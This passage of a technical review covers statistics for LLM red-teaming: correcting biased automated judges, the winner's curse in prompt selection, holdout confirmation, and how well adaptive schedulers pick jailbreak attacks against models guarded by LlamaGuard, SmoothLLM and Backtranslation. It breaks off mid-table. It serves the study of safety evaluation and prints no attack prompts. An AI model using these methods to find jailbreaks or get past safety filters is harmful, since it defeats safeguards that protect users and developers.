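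The proof compares two situations that produce the same measured rates. In the first, which is the example above, A was the better prompt, but B had the higher measured rate (18.75% against 13.5%) because the judge made more false positives on it. In the second, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 on both prompts, and B really is better, succeeding 16% of the time against A's 10%. Any rule that uses only judge scores must choose A equally often in both situations, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however many scores it collects.

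The theorem is a worst-case result that allows the bias to take any form. A tester who knows that the judge's error rates are nearly equal across candidates can still choose well from its scores, but learning this requires some verdicts that are more reliable than the judge's.

A second part of the theorem shows that averaging those verdicts can overstate the true rate when humans mostly check responses that the judge flagged, as testers tend to have them do. Suppose p = 0.10, the judge has the usual rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and humans check half of its positives but only one in 20 of its negatives. The human verdicts would average 21%, more than twice the true rate, and further checking under the same rule would not bring the average down.

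Ao and colleagues correct for this by recording the probability of each check. Their estimate of a candidate's success rate is

average judge score + average of (A/π) × (human verdict − judge score)

where A is 1 if a human checked the response and 0 if not, and π is the probability with which the tester had decided to check it. A response that had a 5% chance of a check counts 20 times, to stand in for similar responses that nobody checked. Every response needs some minimum chance of being checked, because the tester can learn nothing about the judge's errors in a region that humans never see. The same reasoning supports letting a few rejects through a proxy screen at random.

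The PP-LUCB algorithm evaluates the current leader and its closest rival in each round. It sends more responses to humans where the judge has disagreed with them most, and it stops when the leader's confidence interval lies entirely above all the others. If there is a unique best candidate, the algorithm finds it with the probability the tester set in advance. But it is a fixed-confidence rule, so it can exceed any budget, and a low minimum rate of human checking makes its intervals very wide.

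In simulations with four options that succeeded 40% to 70% of the time, aiming the human checks in this way cost 48% to 50% less than spreading them evenly. When the bias differed between options, a rule that used only the judge's scores never found the best one. The tests on real data gave mixed results:

| Task | Options | Gap between the top two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 3 | 0.17 | Best option in 40 of 40 runs, with 10% of responses checked |
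| Queue design | 6 | 0.015 between the top two groups | Best group in 75% of runs with 6% checked and 85% with 50% checked |
| MT-Bench (comparing chatbots) | 6 | Small | Best option in 32% of 40 runs |

The reported 90% reduction in human work on the support tickets is relative to checking every response. In the queue task, two options were exactly tied, so the result counts the best group instead of the best option. Every run in that task used all 500 allowed steps, so those percentages describe the leader at the cut-off, not a choice the algorithm had certified. Choosing among six chatbots at random would be right 17% of the time, so 32% is a modest improvement. Red-team candidates often differ by only one or two percentage points, so they resemble the queue and chatbot tasks much more than the tickets.

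Rare successes cause a further problem. If p = 1% and the judge has an FPR of 0.3, the judge and the humans disagree on about 30% of responses. The correction term then varies so much that a tester who checks responses at random would need about 21 times as many human verdicts as one who ignored the judge and averaged the human verdicts. In a November 2026 revision of the paper, Ao and colleagues address this by allowing the tester to replace the judge's raw score with a prediction learned from earlier checks. For this judge, the prediction would be about 0.03 for a positive verdict from the judge and close to 0 for a negative one.

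The revision also considers cases where a single human label, such as the correct category for a customer's request, can score several candidates. In simulations with three options, sharing labels cut the total cost by 11% when the options' results were independent and by 56% when they were correlated. Red-teamers will rarely benefit, because each prompt gets a different response and somebody has to read each one.

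### Bandit rules that use cheap scores

Multi-fidelity bandits choose between a cheap, biased source and a costly, accurate one each time they evaluate a candidate. Most versions assume that the tester knows a limit on the cheap source's error. If every cheap score is within ζ of the true success probability, a candidate that scores more than 2ζ below the leader cannot be the best, so the tester can drop it without a costly evaluation. This saves money only if ζ is small compared with the gaps between candidates. A judge with an FPR of 0.3 gives a prompt with p = 0.01 a score of 0.306, an error of almost 0.3. When every candidate succeeds less than 10% of the time, a limit that large can't rule any of them out.

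*Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies cheap sources that get better with use. Its algorithm, TACC, uses the cheap source for a candidate until random noise is no longer the main problem. An ordinary rule would then switch to the costly source, but TACC first checks whether a few more cheap evaluations would lower the error bound enough to matter. If so, it continues with the cheap source, provided the extra evaluations cost no more than one costly evaluation.

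One experiment compared TACC with three alternatives on four prompts for a language task, where a costly evaluation was 500 times the price of a cheap one. Performance was measured by cost-weighted regret, which multiplies the money spent on each inferior prompt by that prompt's gap from the best one. TACC averaged 4,023 over 200 runs, compared with 5,201 for the same algorithm without the extra cheap evaluations, 5,359 for a standard multi-fidelity rule, and 5,083 for plain UCB with only costly evaluations. Cheap evaluations brought no clear benefit unless the rule took the improvement into account.

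TACC's conditions are hard to meet in red-teaming. The tester must know in advance how fast the cheap source improves, and in the main experiment a formula produced that improvement. The theory also assumes that using the source on one candidate improves it for that candidate only. A judge becomes more accurate when humans correct it, not just by giving verdicts. Those corrections cost money, and retraining the judge would change its verdicts on all the candidates at once. Lu and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their measure also counts losses incurred before the final choice, whereas a red-teamer cares only about the final choice.

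Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, need no limit on the bias at all. They start with the average of the true results and adjust it using a cheap surrogate score, which is available both for the evaluated cases and for a large pool of unevaluated ones:

average true result − λ × (average surrogate score of evaluated cases − average surrogate score of the pool)

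If the evaluated cases have a higher average surrogate score than the pool, their true results are probably higher than the pool's too, so the formula lowers the estimate. A constant bias in the surrogate cancels out because it shifts both averages equally. The tester estimates the weight λ from the data, and it is close to zero when the surrogate is uninformative. With a large pool, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the surrogate and the true result, so the tester needs a fraction ρ² fewer true results for the same precision.

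The method needs both scores for every evaluated case, and the pool must come from the same distribution as those cases. A red-teamer would have to generate many responses to a candidate, run the cheap judge on all of them and ask humans about some. This saves human verdicts but not calls to the target. A score based only on the prompt's text doesn't help, because it is the same for every response to that prompt and can't show which responses were lucky. The proofs cover normally distributed results or large batches, and concern the total reward earned while learning. The reduction in variance would also help a final choice, but Ji and colleagues give no bound on the probability of choosing the wrong candidate.

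How much the method saves depends on the judge and on p. These are the shares of human verdicts that it would save with an unlimited pool of responses:

| Judge | Saving at p = 50% | Saving at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 | 38% | 1.7% |
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.03 | 76% | 20% |
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.001 | 82% | 81% |

A judge with many false positives is almost useless here when successes are rare, but its verdicts can still help decide which items humans should check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks each item with a probability proportional to how uncertain its human label is, given the judges' scores and the results of earlier checks. With the judge in the first row and p = 1%, that means checking items the judge marks positive about 4.5 times as often as those it marks negative. If the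 tester weights the results correctly, this saves about 38% of the human verdicts instead of 1.7%.

Gao and colleagues' method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within five percentage points either way in a test on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The best alternative needed about 1,100. The method estimates one average at a time, so a red-teamer would have to combine it with a rule for choosing among candidates. A five-point margin is also too wide to distinguish a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time from one that succeeds 2% of the time.

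## How much of the winner's measured success is luck?

Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate of a chosen prompt is usually too high. The tester chose the prompt because it scored well, and a high score is usually partly luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### Two hundred equally good prompts

Suppose a tester evaluates 200 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. Any one prompt has a 1.1% chance of succeeding at least six times, which is a measured rate of 30% or more. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is 1 − 0.98875²⁰⁰, or about 90%. On average, the winner's measured rate is 32%. Picking the winner does no harm, because every prompt is equally good, but a tester who reports 32% overstates its true rate by 22 percentage points.

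*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that this is a general problem. The winner's measured rate is at least as high as the truly best candidate's, and the winner's p is no higher than the best candidate's. The winner's rate therefore overstates its p by at least as much as the best candidate's rate overstates its own. If each candidate's rate is right on average, the winner's is too high on average, unless the tester always picks the best candidate.

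With p = 0.10 for every prompt, the size of the error depends on the number of candidates and the number of evaluations:

| Candidates | Evaluations of each | Winner's average measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 21% |
| 50 | 20 | 27% |
| 200 | 20 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 38% |
| 200 | 100 | 19% |
| 200 | 500 | 14% |

Testing ten times as many prompts adds only about 7 points to the winner's measured success rate, while running five times as many evaluations per prompt cuts the overstatement from 22 points to 9. Spreading a fixed budget over more prompts increases the overstatement both by adding candidates and by leaving fewer evaluations for each.

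Some prompts in a real pool are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. The next table is still based on 200 prompts, 20 evaluations of each and an average p of 0.10, but p now varies between prompts according to a Beta distribution.

| Standard deviation of p | Winner's measured rate | Winner's true p | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 10.0% | 21.8 points |
| 0.05 | 40.5% | 21.1% | 19.4 points |
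| 0.10 | 60.0% | 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The overstatement shrinks slowly as the options' true values spread apart. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, give an example with three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) puts the average overstatement, or "disappointment", at 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart. The original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which made the overstatement appear to fall much faster.

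The winner's measured success rate still tends to be too high when weak candidates are dropped early, as in sequential halving. Sequential halving biases a candidate's measured rate downward only on average over all runs, including those the candidate loses.

### Shrinking the score towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each measured rate towards a prior expectation. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use a version that takes the prior from the data:

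estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × average rate of the pool

w = V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

V_true is the variance of p between candidates, and V_noise is the variance that random results add to a measured rate. With s evaluations per candidate, V_noise is the average of p(1 − p)/s over the pool. The tester can estimate V_true by subtracting V_noise from the variance of the measured rates.

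In the middle row of the last table, the measured rates have a variance of 0.0069. Randomness in the results accounts for 0.0044 of it, which leaves 0.0025 for V_true and makes w = 0.36. A prompt with 7 successes in 20 then has an estimated p of 0.19 instead of 0.35. On average, luck accounts for a share 1 − w of the winner's lead over the pool average. This share is 100%, 64% and 29% in the three rows.

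Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the overstatement when scores follow a bell curve:

overstatement = (1 − w) × standard deviation of the measured rates × κ

where κ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.75 for 200. For the 200 equal prompts the formula gives 18 points. The exact figure is 22, because counts of rare successes have a longer upper tail than a bell curve.

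Shrinkage more than halved the estimated improvement in one product. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested the instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in eight rounds. In each round they compared up to three new versions with the current one and adopted the version that most improved the share of users who returned the next day. Chaining the measured gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%, while chaining the shrunken gains gave 13.2%. Only two of the eight rounds were convincing on their own.

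Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when every candidate has the same number of evaluations, but it can when the numbers differ, as they do under most adaptive rules. In the pool with w = 0.36 at 20 evaluations, a prompt with 3 successes in 5 has a higher raw success rate than one with 12 in 30, but a lower shrunken estimate (0.16 versus 0.24). *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that choosing by shrunken estimates gives results at least as good on average as choosing by raw rates, if the assumed distribution of p is right.

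That condition often fails in red-teaming. Berman and colleagues warn that the formula can lower a candidate's estimated success rate too much when the candidate is far better than the rest. In the earlier pool, where 1% of prompts have p = 0.4 and the others 0.02, a prompt with 8 successes in 20 is almost certainly one of the strong ones, yet the formula estimates its success rate at 0.24. With few candidates, the estimate of V_true is also unreliable.

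### Keeping some scores out of the choice

A tester can avoid assumptions about the pool by sample splitting, which means choosing the winner with one part of the results and estimating its success with the rest. Splitting removes the overstatement, but it leaves less data for the choice and widens the confidence interval. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by repeating the process with the two parts swapped and averaging the results. Berman and colleagues compared sample splitting with several alternatives in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected score did best when they were very different.

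No method was best for every purpose, partly because estimating the winner's success rate accurately and choosing a good candidate are different aims. If the winner has a measured rate of 0.32 but a true rate of p = 0.10, and the best candidate has p = 0.15, the measured rate is 0.22 above the winner's p and 0.17 above the best p. The regret is the 0.05 gap between the two true rates. It depends only on which candidate is chosen, so using all the data to pick the highest measured rate worked well for keeping regret low.

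Suppose a selection rule takes J new scores per candidate and picks the candidate with the highest average. The rule's value is the average true mean of the candidates it picks. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, October 2026) shows that a tester who already has K independent scores for each candidate can use them to estimate this value without bias only if J is less than K.

In their example, each candidate has K = 3 scores, one per column, and the tester uses J = 2 of them to pick a winner. The tester picks with columns 1 and 2 and records the winner's score in column 3, then repeats this with columns 2 and 3 (recording column 1) and columns 3 and 1 (recording column 2). No recorded score helped choose its own winner, so the average of the three is an unbiased estimate of the value of choosing with two scores. However, the tester has three scores and would prefer to choose with all of them.

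The smallest case shows why the tester cannot do better. Two prompts have success probabilities p₁ and p₂, and each has one verdict. A tester who picks the higher verdict, and flips a coin if they are equal, gets a prompt whose success probability is on average

(p₁ + p₂)/2 + (p₁ − p₂)²/2

This formula contains p₁². The average of any quantity calculated from one verdict per prompt can contain p₁ but not p₁², so no such average can equal the formula for all values of p₁ and p₂.

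The tester can use all the existing scores to choose the winner and then evaluate it once more. The new score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's success rate. For the 200 prompts, this takes 4,001 evaluations instead of 4,000. But a single verdict of 0 or 1 is a very imprecise estimate, so in practice the tester needs many new evaluations.

Requiring the estimate to be unbiased also makes it less accurate. Let σ² be the variance of a single score. If the tester leaves out one score at a time (J = K − 1) and scores follow a bell curve, the worst-case squared error of the best unbiased estimate is of order σ²/√K. Allowing some bias reduces it to order σ²/K. For two equally good candidates with 20 scores each, Shah and Li's formulas give a squared error of 0.10σ² for their method and 0.05σ² for reporting the winner's average.

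Either method can have the smaller squared error in larger pools. In a simulation with eight equal candidates and 16 scores each, the holdout method's squared error was smaller when the rule chose among random groups of four (0.045 against 0.080) but larger when it chose among all eight (0.182 against 0.150). The slow σ²/√K rate comes from leaving out so little. If J stays fixed while K grows, and scores are bounded, the error falls in proportion to 1/K.

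All of this requires independent scores. If a candidate's scores share part of their error, the left-out column contains some of the same error that helped the candidate win. In Shah and Li's simulation, with eight scores per candidate and true means between 0 and 1, the estimate was too high by 0.04 when the correlation between scores was 0.1, and by 0.14 when it was 0.4. Cached responses are the worst case for a red-teamer. Shah and Li recommend random call order and separate sessions to expose such problems. They used only artificial scores, so they do not know how independent a real judge's scores are.

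### Searches that reuse their test items

A prompt can also score well because the tester happened to choose goals or questions that suit it. Running it again on the same items would not reveal this. The risk is greatest when a system rewrites its prompts many times and checks every version against the same small set of items.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) presents a correction for such searches. The method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist of prompts after the search ends. It then randomly splits a separate set of test items in half, uses one half to give each prompt a weight and the other to measure performance, and repeats this ten times. A bootstrap, which randomly reweights the items, then gives a confidence interval without rerunning the search.

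Tests of SIREN used mathematics and law questions, eleven open models and two search methods. Reporting the winner's score overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

That comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. A prompt scoring 0.40 gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one scoring 0.30, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average, but a red-teamer who keeps one prompt needs to know how that prompt performs. A better guide to the luck is the difference between the winner's score and the score from a single split, where one half is used to choose the prompt and the other to measure it. That difference was 0.2 to 1.8 points. SIREN's soft weights make its intervals more reliable. When two prompts were nearly tied, nominal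 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time with a strict choice of winner and at least 93.7% of the time with soft weights.

Hu and Tang's October study found much larger errors in self-improving loops. A Qwen model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored them on a fixed set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. After 20 rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final score with accuracy on 600 other items. They fixed the design in advance and used two model sizes and three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' messages, and solving school mathematics problems.

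The final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the other items when selection used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256. In another experiment, which started from a competent instruction, the measured gains from loops with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. With 16 items, the measured gain from GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, was 18.8 points on the bank messages, but the real gain was 1.2.

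Luck can also carry over from round to round. If lucky items raised the current instruction's score, a slightly better rewrite may score lower and be rejected. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this, but they could not show that it made the loops miss real improvements.

### Reserving part of the budget

The simplest protection is a confirmation stage at the end of the search:

1. Before the search, set aside part of the budget for fresh evaluations.
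2. Search with the rest, then name one or a few finalists and stop changing them.
3. Run the finalists again in a new session, in random order and with caching off.
4. Calculate the success rate and its interval from the fresh results alone.

The fresh evaluations have to match the chosen objective. If the claim is about success across many goals, the tester needs new goals as well as new responses. Fresh evaluations don't reduce the judge's bias unless a better judge scores them.

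To estimate p to within h either way with 95% confidence, the tester needs about

r = 3.84 × p(1 − p)/h²

fresh evaluations of each finalist, and can use the shrunken estimate as a first guess at p. For h = 0.05 this is 138 evaluations if p = 0.10 and 323 if p = 0.30.

Consider a finalist with 7 successes in 20 during the search and 14 in 100 fresh evaluations. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula when successes are rare, is

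(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(r − x)/r + z²/4)) / (r + z²)

where x is the number of fresh successes and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With x = 14 and r = 100, this becomes (15.92 ± 7.07)/103.84, or 8.5% to 22.1%. The tester should report a rate of 14% with that interval. Adding in the 20 earlier evaluations would raise the rate to 17.5% and bring back some of the luck.

Picking the best of several finalists by their fresh results brings back the winner's curse, though a smaller one. If five finalists each have a true success rate of 10% and get 100 fresh evaluations, the highest measured rate will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this by naming the winner before the fresh evaluations begin. Alternatively, the tester can give each finalist a 99% interval, which makes it at least 95% likely that all five intervals contain the true rates. A 99% interval needs about 1.7 times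 as many evaluations as a 95% interval of the same width.

An obvious objection is that every reserved evaluation weakens the search. For the pool with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a total budget of 4,000, the cost is as follows:

| Fresh evaluations of the winner | Evaluations of each candidate in the search | Winner's average true p | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 45.7% | no fresh estimate |
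| 400 | 18 | 45.1% | about 5 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 41.4% | about 2 points |

Reserving a tenth of the budget lowers the winner's p by only about half a point and replaces a measured rate that is 14 points too high. Reserving half lowers p by more than 4 points and adds little useful precision. Reserving a tenth also has a modest effect when strong prompts are rare. If 1% of prompts are strong, drawing 269 instead of 299 lowers the chance of including at least one from 95% to 93%.

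The objection is stronger when the tester confirms every step of a search. Hu and Tang tried a rule that picked the best rewrite on half of the selection items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, this rule ended 1.6 points below keeping whatever scored better, although the difference could be chance. A rule that used a pilot study to set the threshold ended 2.1 points below. A standard significance test lost 7.4 points on the question-sorting task with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected too many real improvements. PACE, a sequential test that they tried on single decisions, requires at least eight more wins than losses, which 16 items rarely provide.

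Checking once at the end worked better. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search had used. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as many of the gains, so detecting a difference of a few points would take several hundred items.

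### When one success is enough

If a tester only has to prove that a failure exists, one saved response that an expert has confirmed as harmful is enough. It doesn't matter how many prompts the tester tried or how lucky this one was, so the budget is better spent on searching and on checking the response than on rerunning the prompt. Reruns measure how often the prompt succeeds. If it succeeds 5% of the time, ten reruns will all fail about 60% of the time, even though the original finding was genuine.

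The tester needs to know the prompt's success rate to use the prompt as a regression test, compare two targets or say how easily an attacker could repeat the attack. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore lists reproducibility (whether a fault reappears in independent trials) separately from the number of faults found.

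Success rates matter most when no prompt succeeds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the value of such a result depends on how often the same test would succeed against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If 1 prompt in 1,000 succeeds against an unsafe model and 1 in 2,000 against a safe one, a run of 520 prompts without a success is only 1.3 times as likely with the safe model. A test that often succeeds against unsafe models is still uninformative if it succeeds just as often against safe ones.

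## What have red-teaming systems gained from adaptive selection?

Several red-teaming systems now use earlier results to decide what to try next. Most choose a kind of attack or an instruction for a generator, then produce a new prompt from that choice, while few choose among finished prompts. A higher success rate can therefore come from choosing better or from having better options. The clearest way to separate these effects is to compare the system with random selection from the same options, using the same number of evaluations, but only some published studies do this.

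### Choosing single inputs from a large pool

An early example is Bayesian red teaming, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. It selects single user inputs from pools of 63,000 to a million. The main budget was 20,000 tests of BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, and a classifier scored the replies.

The method first tests a random sample of inputs. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of each untested input from its embedding and attaches a margin of uncertainty, much as TRIPLE-GSE predicts scores for ordinary prompts. The next batch consists of the inputs with the largest expected improvement in

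classifier score − λ × similarity to the successes already found

where λ controls how much variety counts. The classifier's score runs from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 is a success. Because the aim is to collect many successes, the calculation treats each earlier success as if it had scored exactly 0. Without that cap, the search would keep chasing higher scores instead of new successes.

The table shows, for three of the five pools, the percentage of the 20,000 tests that succeeded. "Cheap ranking" means testing the inputs that the classifier scores as most offensive, which requires scoring the whole pool but no extra calls to the chatbot.

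| Selection | Model-written questions (1 million) | Ordinary dialogue (116,000) | Adversarial dialogue (63,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% | 1.1% | 25.2% |
| Surrogate model | 10.3% | 4.3% | 50.2% |
| Cheap ranking | 7.8% | 4.8% | 57.2% |
| Cheap ranking and surrogate model | 12.4% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Surrogate model, with edited inputs | 39.1% | 44.0% | 65.2% |

The methods in the first two rows differ only in how they select inputs, so comparing them is a fair test of selection. The gain on ordinary dialogue is small, but the pool left little room for a larger one. If 1.1% of the 116,000 inputs work, the pool holds about 1,300 successes, and the surrogate model found about 860 of them. A perfect selection rule would have reached a success rate of at most 6.4%. The edited version reached 44%, far more than selection alone could have achieved, because it replaced words in the inputs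 and so created successes that the pool did not contain.

The simple proxy ranking did at least as well as the surrogate model on two of these three pools, and adding the surrogate model to the ranking made almost no difference on those two. A tester who already has a useful proxy may therefore gain little from a more elaborate selection rule.

Bayesian red teaming tests each input at most once, so it can't distinguish a reliable prompt from a lucky one. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests individual prompts repeatedly, but its aim is to estimate how many of them elicit a behaviour more often than a set rate. On every dataset except JBB, a benchmark of harmful requests, its adaptive rules reduced the uncertainty of that estimate faster than testing the prompts in rotation with the same budget.

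### Ordering a library of 30 attacks

In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, an option is a whole attack method, which turns whatever goal comes next into a prompt. For each goal, a scheduler puts the library's 30 methods in order, and the tester runs them until one succeeds or five have failed. There are four schedulers:

- Historical order ranks the attacks by their success rates on 50 other goals.
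- Model order asks GPT-4o for a ranking, based on the historical rates and on descriptions of the attacks and the target.
- Thompson sampling starts from the historical rates and updates them after each goal.
- Model order with feedback adjusts GPT-4o's ranking using the results on earlier goals.

Thompson sampling keeps a Beta distribution over each attack's success rate. If the historical success rate is h, the parameters start at a = 5h + 1 and b = 5(1 − h) + 1, so the history carries the weight of five evaluations. Before each goal, the scheduler draws a random value from every distribution and tries the attacks in order, highest value first. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. An attack with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high value and another chance.

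The study covered three target models and, for GPT-5.2, three defences. Backtranslation infers the underlying request from the model's reply, SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of the prompt, and LlamaGuard is a classifier that screens inputs and outputs. Each cell gives the percentage of 100 goals achieved on the first attempt, then the percentage achieved within five attempts.

| Target | Historical order | Model order | Thompson sampling | Model order with feedback |
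|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2, Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2, SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2, LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

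On undefended GPT-5.2, GPT-4o's ranking raised first-attempt success from 36% to 39% (three goals) and five-attempt success from 77% to 79% (two goals). Even if the new order gained three goals and lost none, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided a quarter of the time. The figures for the model-ranked order are supposed to be averages over five runs, but all 18 published values are whole numbers, so it is unclear how much the runs varied.

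Feedback from earlier goals helped on GPT-5.2 but not on the two easier targets. Thompson sampling lowered first-attempt success by about 6 points on DeepSeek and 9 on Gemma, because it used attempts to explore when the historical ranking was already good.

### When the historical ranking goes out of date

The historical rates came from undefended models. With LlamaGuard, the attack previously ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the seventh became the best. When attacks were tried in the historical order, the success rate within five attempts fell from 77% to 19%, and the fourth and fifth attempts added no successes.

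The defence itself caused part of that drop. Model order with feedback recovered 15.6 of the 58 points, so poor ordering caused at least that much of the loss. The best possible order might recover more, but the study reports no figure for it. Under SmoothLLM the schedulers finished within four points of one another, so a new defence does not always make an old ranking useless.

A separate test on the undefended models removed the historical rates altogether. Historical order then becomes random order, which provides the missing baseline:

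| Scheduler, without historical rates | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15 / 83 | 18 / 74 | 5 / 19 |
| Model order | 47 / 96 | 34 / 82 | 20 / 55 |
| Thompson sampling | 78 / 96 | 47 / 80 | 40 / 64 |
| Model order with feedback | 47 / 97 | 50 / 82 | 32 / 61 |

On GPT-5.2, the success rate within five attempts was 19% with attacks in random order, 77% with attacks ordered by past success rate, and 79.8% with the best scheduler. Knowing the past success rates therefore accounts for 58 points of the best scheduler's 61-point gain over random order. Measuring those rates takes 1,500 runs (30 attacks on 50 goals), while the test itself allowed at most 500. Thompson sampling reached 64% without them, which is stronger evidence for adaptive selection than anything in the main comparison.

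The random baseline's result is uncertain. The study reports no spread for it, and if it used only one random order, the result depends heavily on which attacks came first. The study also doesn't name the judge that decided which attacks succeeded.

The second table also exposes a weakness in how the fourth scheduler uses feedback. It gives 30 points to the attack that GPT-4o ranks first and 1 point to the last, then adds

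log((1 + earlier successes) / (1 + earlier failures))

Twenty failures in a row subtract only about 3 points, which moves an attack down roughly three places. If GPT-4o's initial ranking is badly wrong, the results can hardly correct it. This is probably why first-attempt success on DeepSeek stayed at 47% with feedback, while Thompson sampling reached 78%. The small effect of feedback also makes the scheduler steadier. When the goals were run in five different orders, its five-attempt success varied by at most 2 points in any setting, compared with 2 to 8 for Thompson sampling.

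### The cost of choosing

Better ordering reduces the number of attempts, but ranking with a language model uses tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. On undefended GPT-5.2, historical order used 3,535 tokens per goal. Model order with feedback cut the tokens spent on attacks to 2,446 but used another 11,885 on the ranking. About 90% of the ranking's input came from a cache, and providers usually charge less for cached input. Even without the cached tokens, the total would be about 3,700, slightly more than with historical order. Thompson sampling used 2,426 tokens and needed no ranking, and its five-attempt success rate was only 2 points lower.

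The cost comparison changes with LlamaGuard, where failed attacks are long and frequent. Historical order used 13,321 tokens per goal, while model order with feedback used 10,731 on attacks. Model order with feedback therefore costs less if cached text is nearly free, and it succeeded on almost twice as many goals.

All four schedulers fix the order of attacks before a goal begins, and the two that use feedback update only after the goal ends. They therefore make no use of the fact that if one attack has just failed on a goal, a similar one will probably fail too. GPT-4o is instructed to put dissimilar attacks near the top, which partly makes up for this.

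### Comparing with the best single attack

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) chooses among 70 fixed attacks with EXP3, a bandit rule that has a theoretical guarantee. EXP3 gives every attack a weight and picks attacks at random in proportion to the weights. When an attack succeeds, its weight rises, and the increase is larger if EXP3 was unlikely to pick it. EXP3 tries one attack on each of 9,036 training goals, while trying all 70 on every goal would take about 630,000 evaluations.

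The guarantee limits how far EXP3's success rate can fall below that of the best single attack in hindsight. It holds even if some goals are much harder than others and arrive in an unfavorable order. The average shortfall is at most of order √(n ln n / T), where n is the number of attacks and T is the number of goals. For 70 attacks and 9,036 goals, that is 0.18 before constants, so the bound allows a loss of 18 percentage points or more.

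Shukla and colleagues describe a transfer setting, in which the tester stops learning after the training goals and uses the final weights on new goals. They compare this to best-arm identification. However, the usual EXP3 bound applies to average performance over the learning run, and the final weights could perform worse than that average. A tester who wants a single attack would also do better to pick the strongest one than to keep sampling in proportion to the weights.

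*RedTWIZ* (2025), a system built for a red-teaming competition with limited access to the targets, also treats attack strategies as arms. It compares rotating through the strategies with UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, which picks the current leader most of the time and a random option otherwise. In one breakdown of the results, rotation succeeded in 24 of 29 cases, UCB in 30 of 36 and Thompson sampling in 22 of 27. These differences are too small to rank the three methods on so few cases.

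### Choosing the request as well as the attack

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with random selection. Each option is an instruction for the generator that combines a harmful request with one or more tactics from a public collection. The 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics form about 672 million request-tactic pairs.

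There are too many combinations to score them all, so each trial draws 500 at random. A small neural network predicts the success of each one from embeddings of its parts, then adds random variation, which is larger where the prediction is less certain. The generator receives the combination with the highest total. The judge, Llama-Guard-2, scores the target's response, and the network learns from that score. Successful combinations are never reused.

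Each rule had 10,000 trials per target, with the same generator and judge. The subtle version of the bandit explores more, and the aggressive version concentrates on what has worked. The table shows the number of successes, with the number of different requests they covered in brackets.

| Target | Random combinations | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
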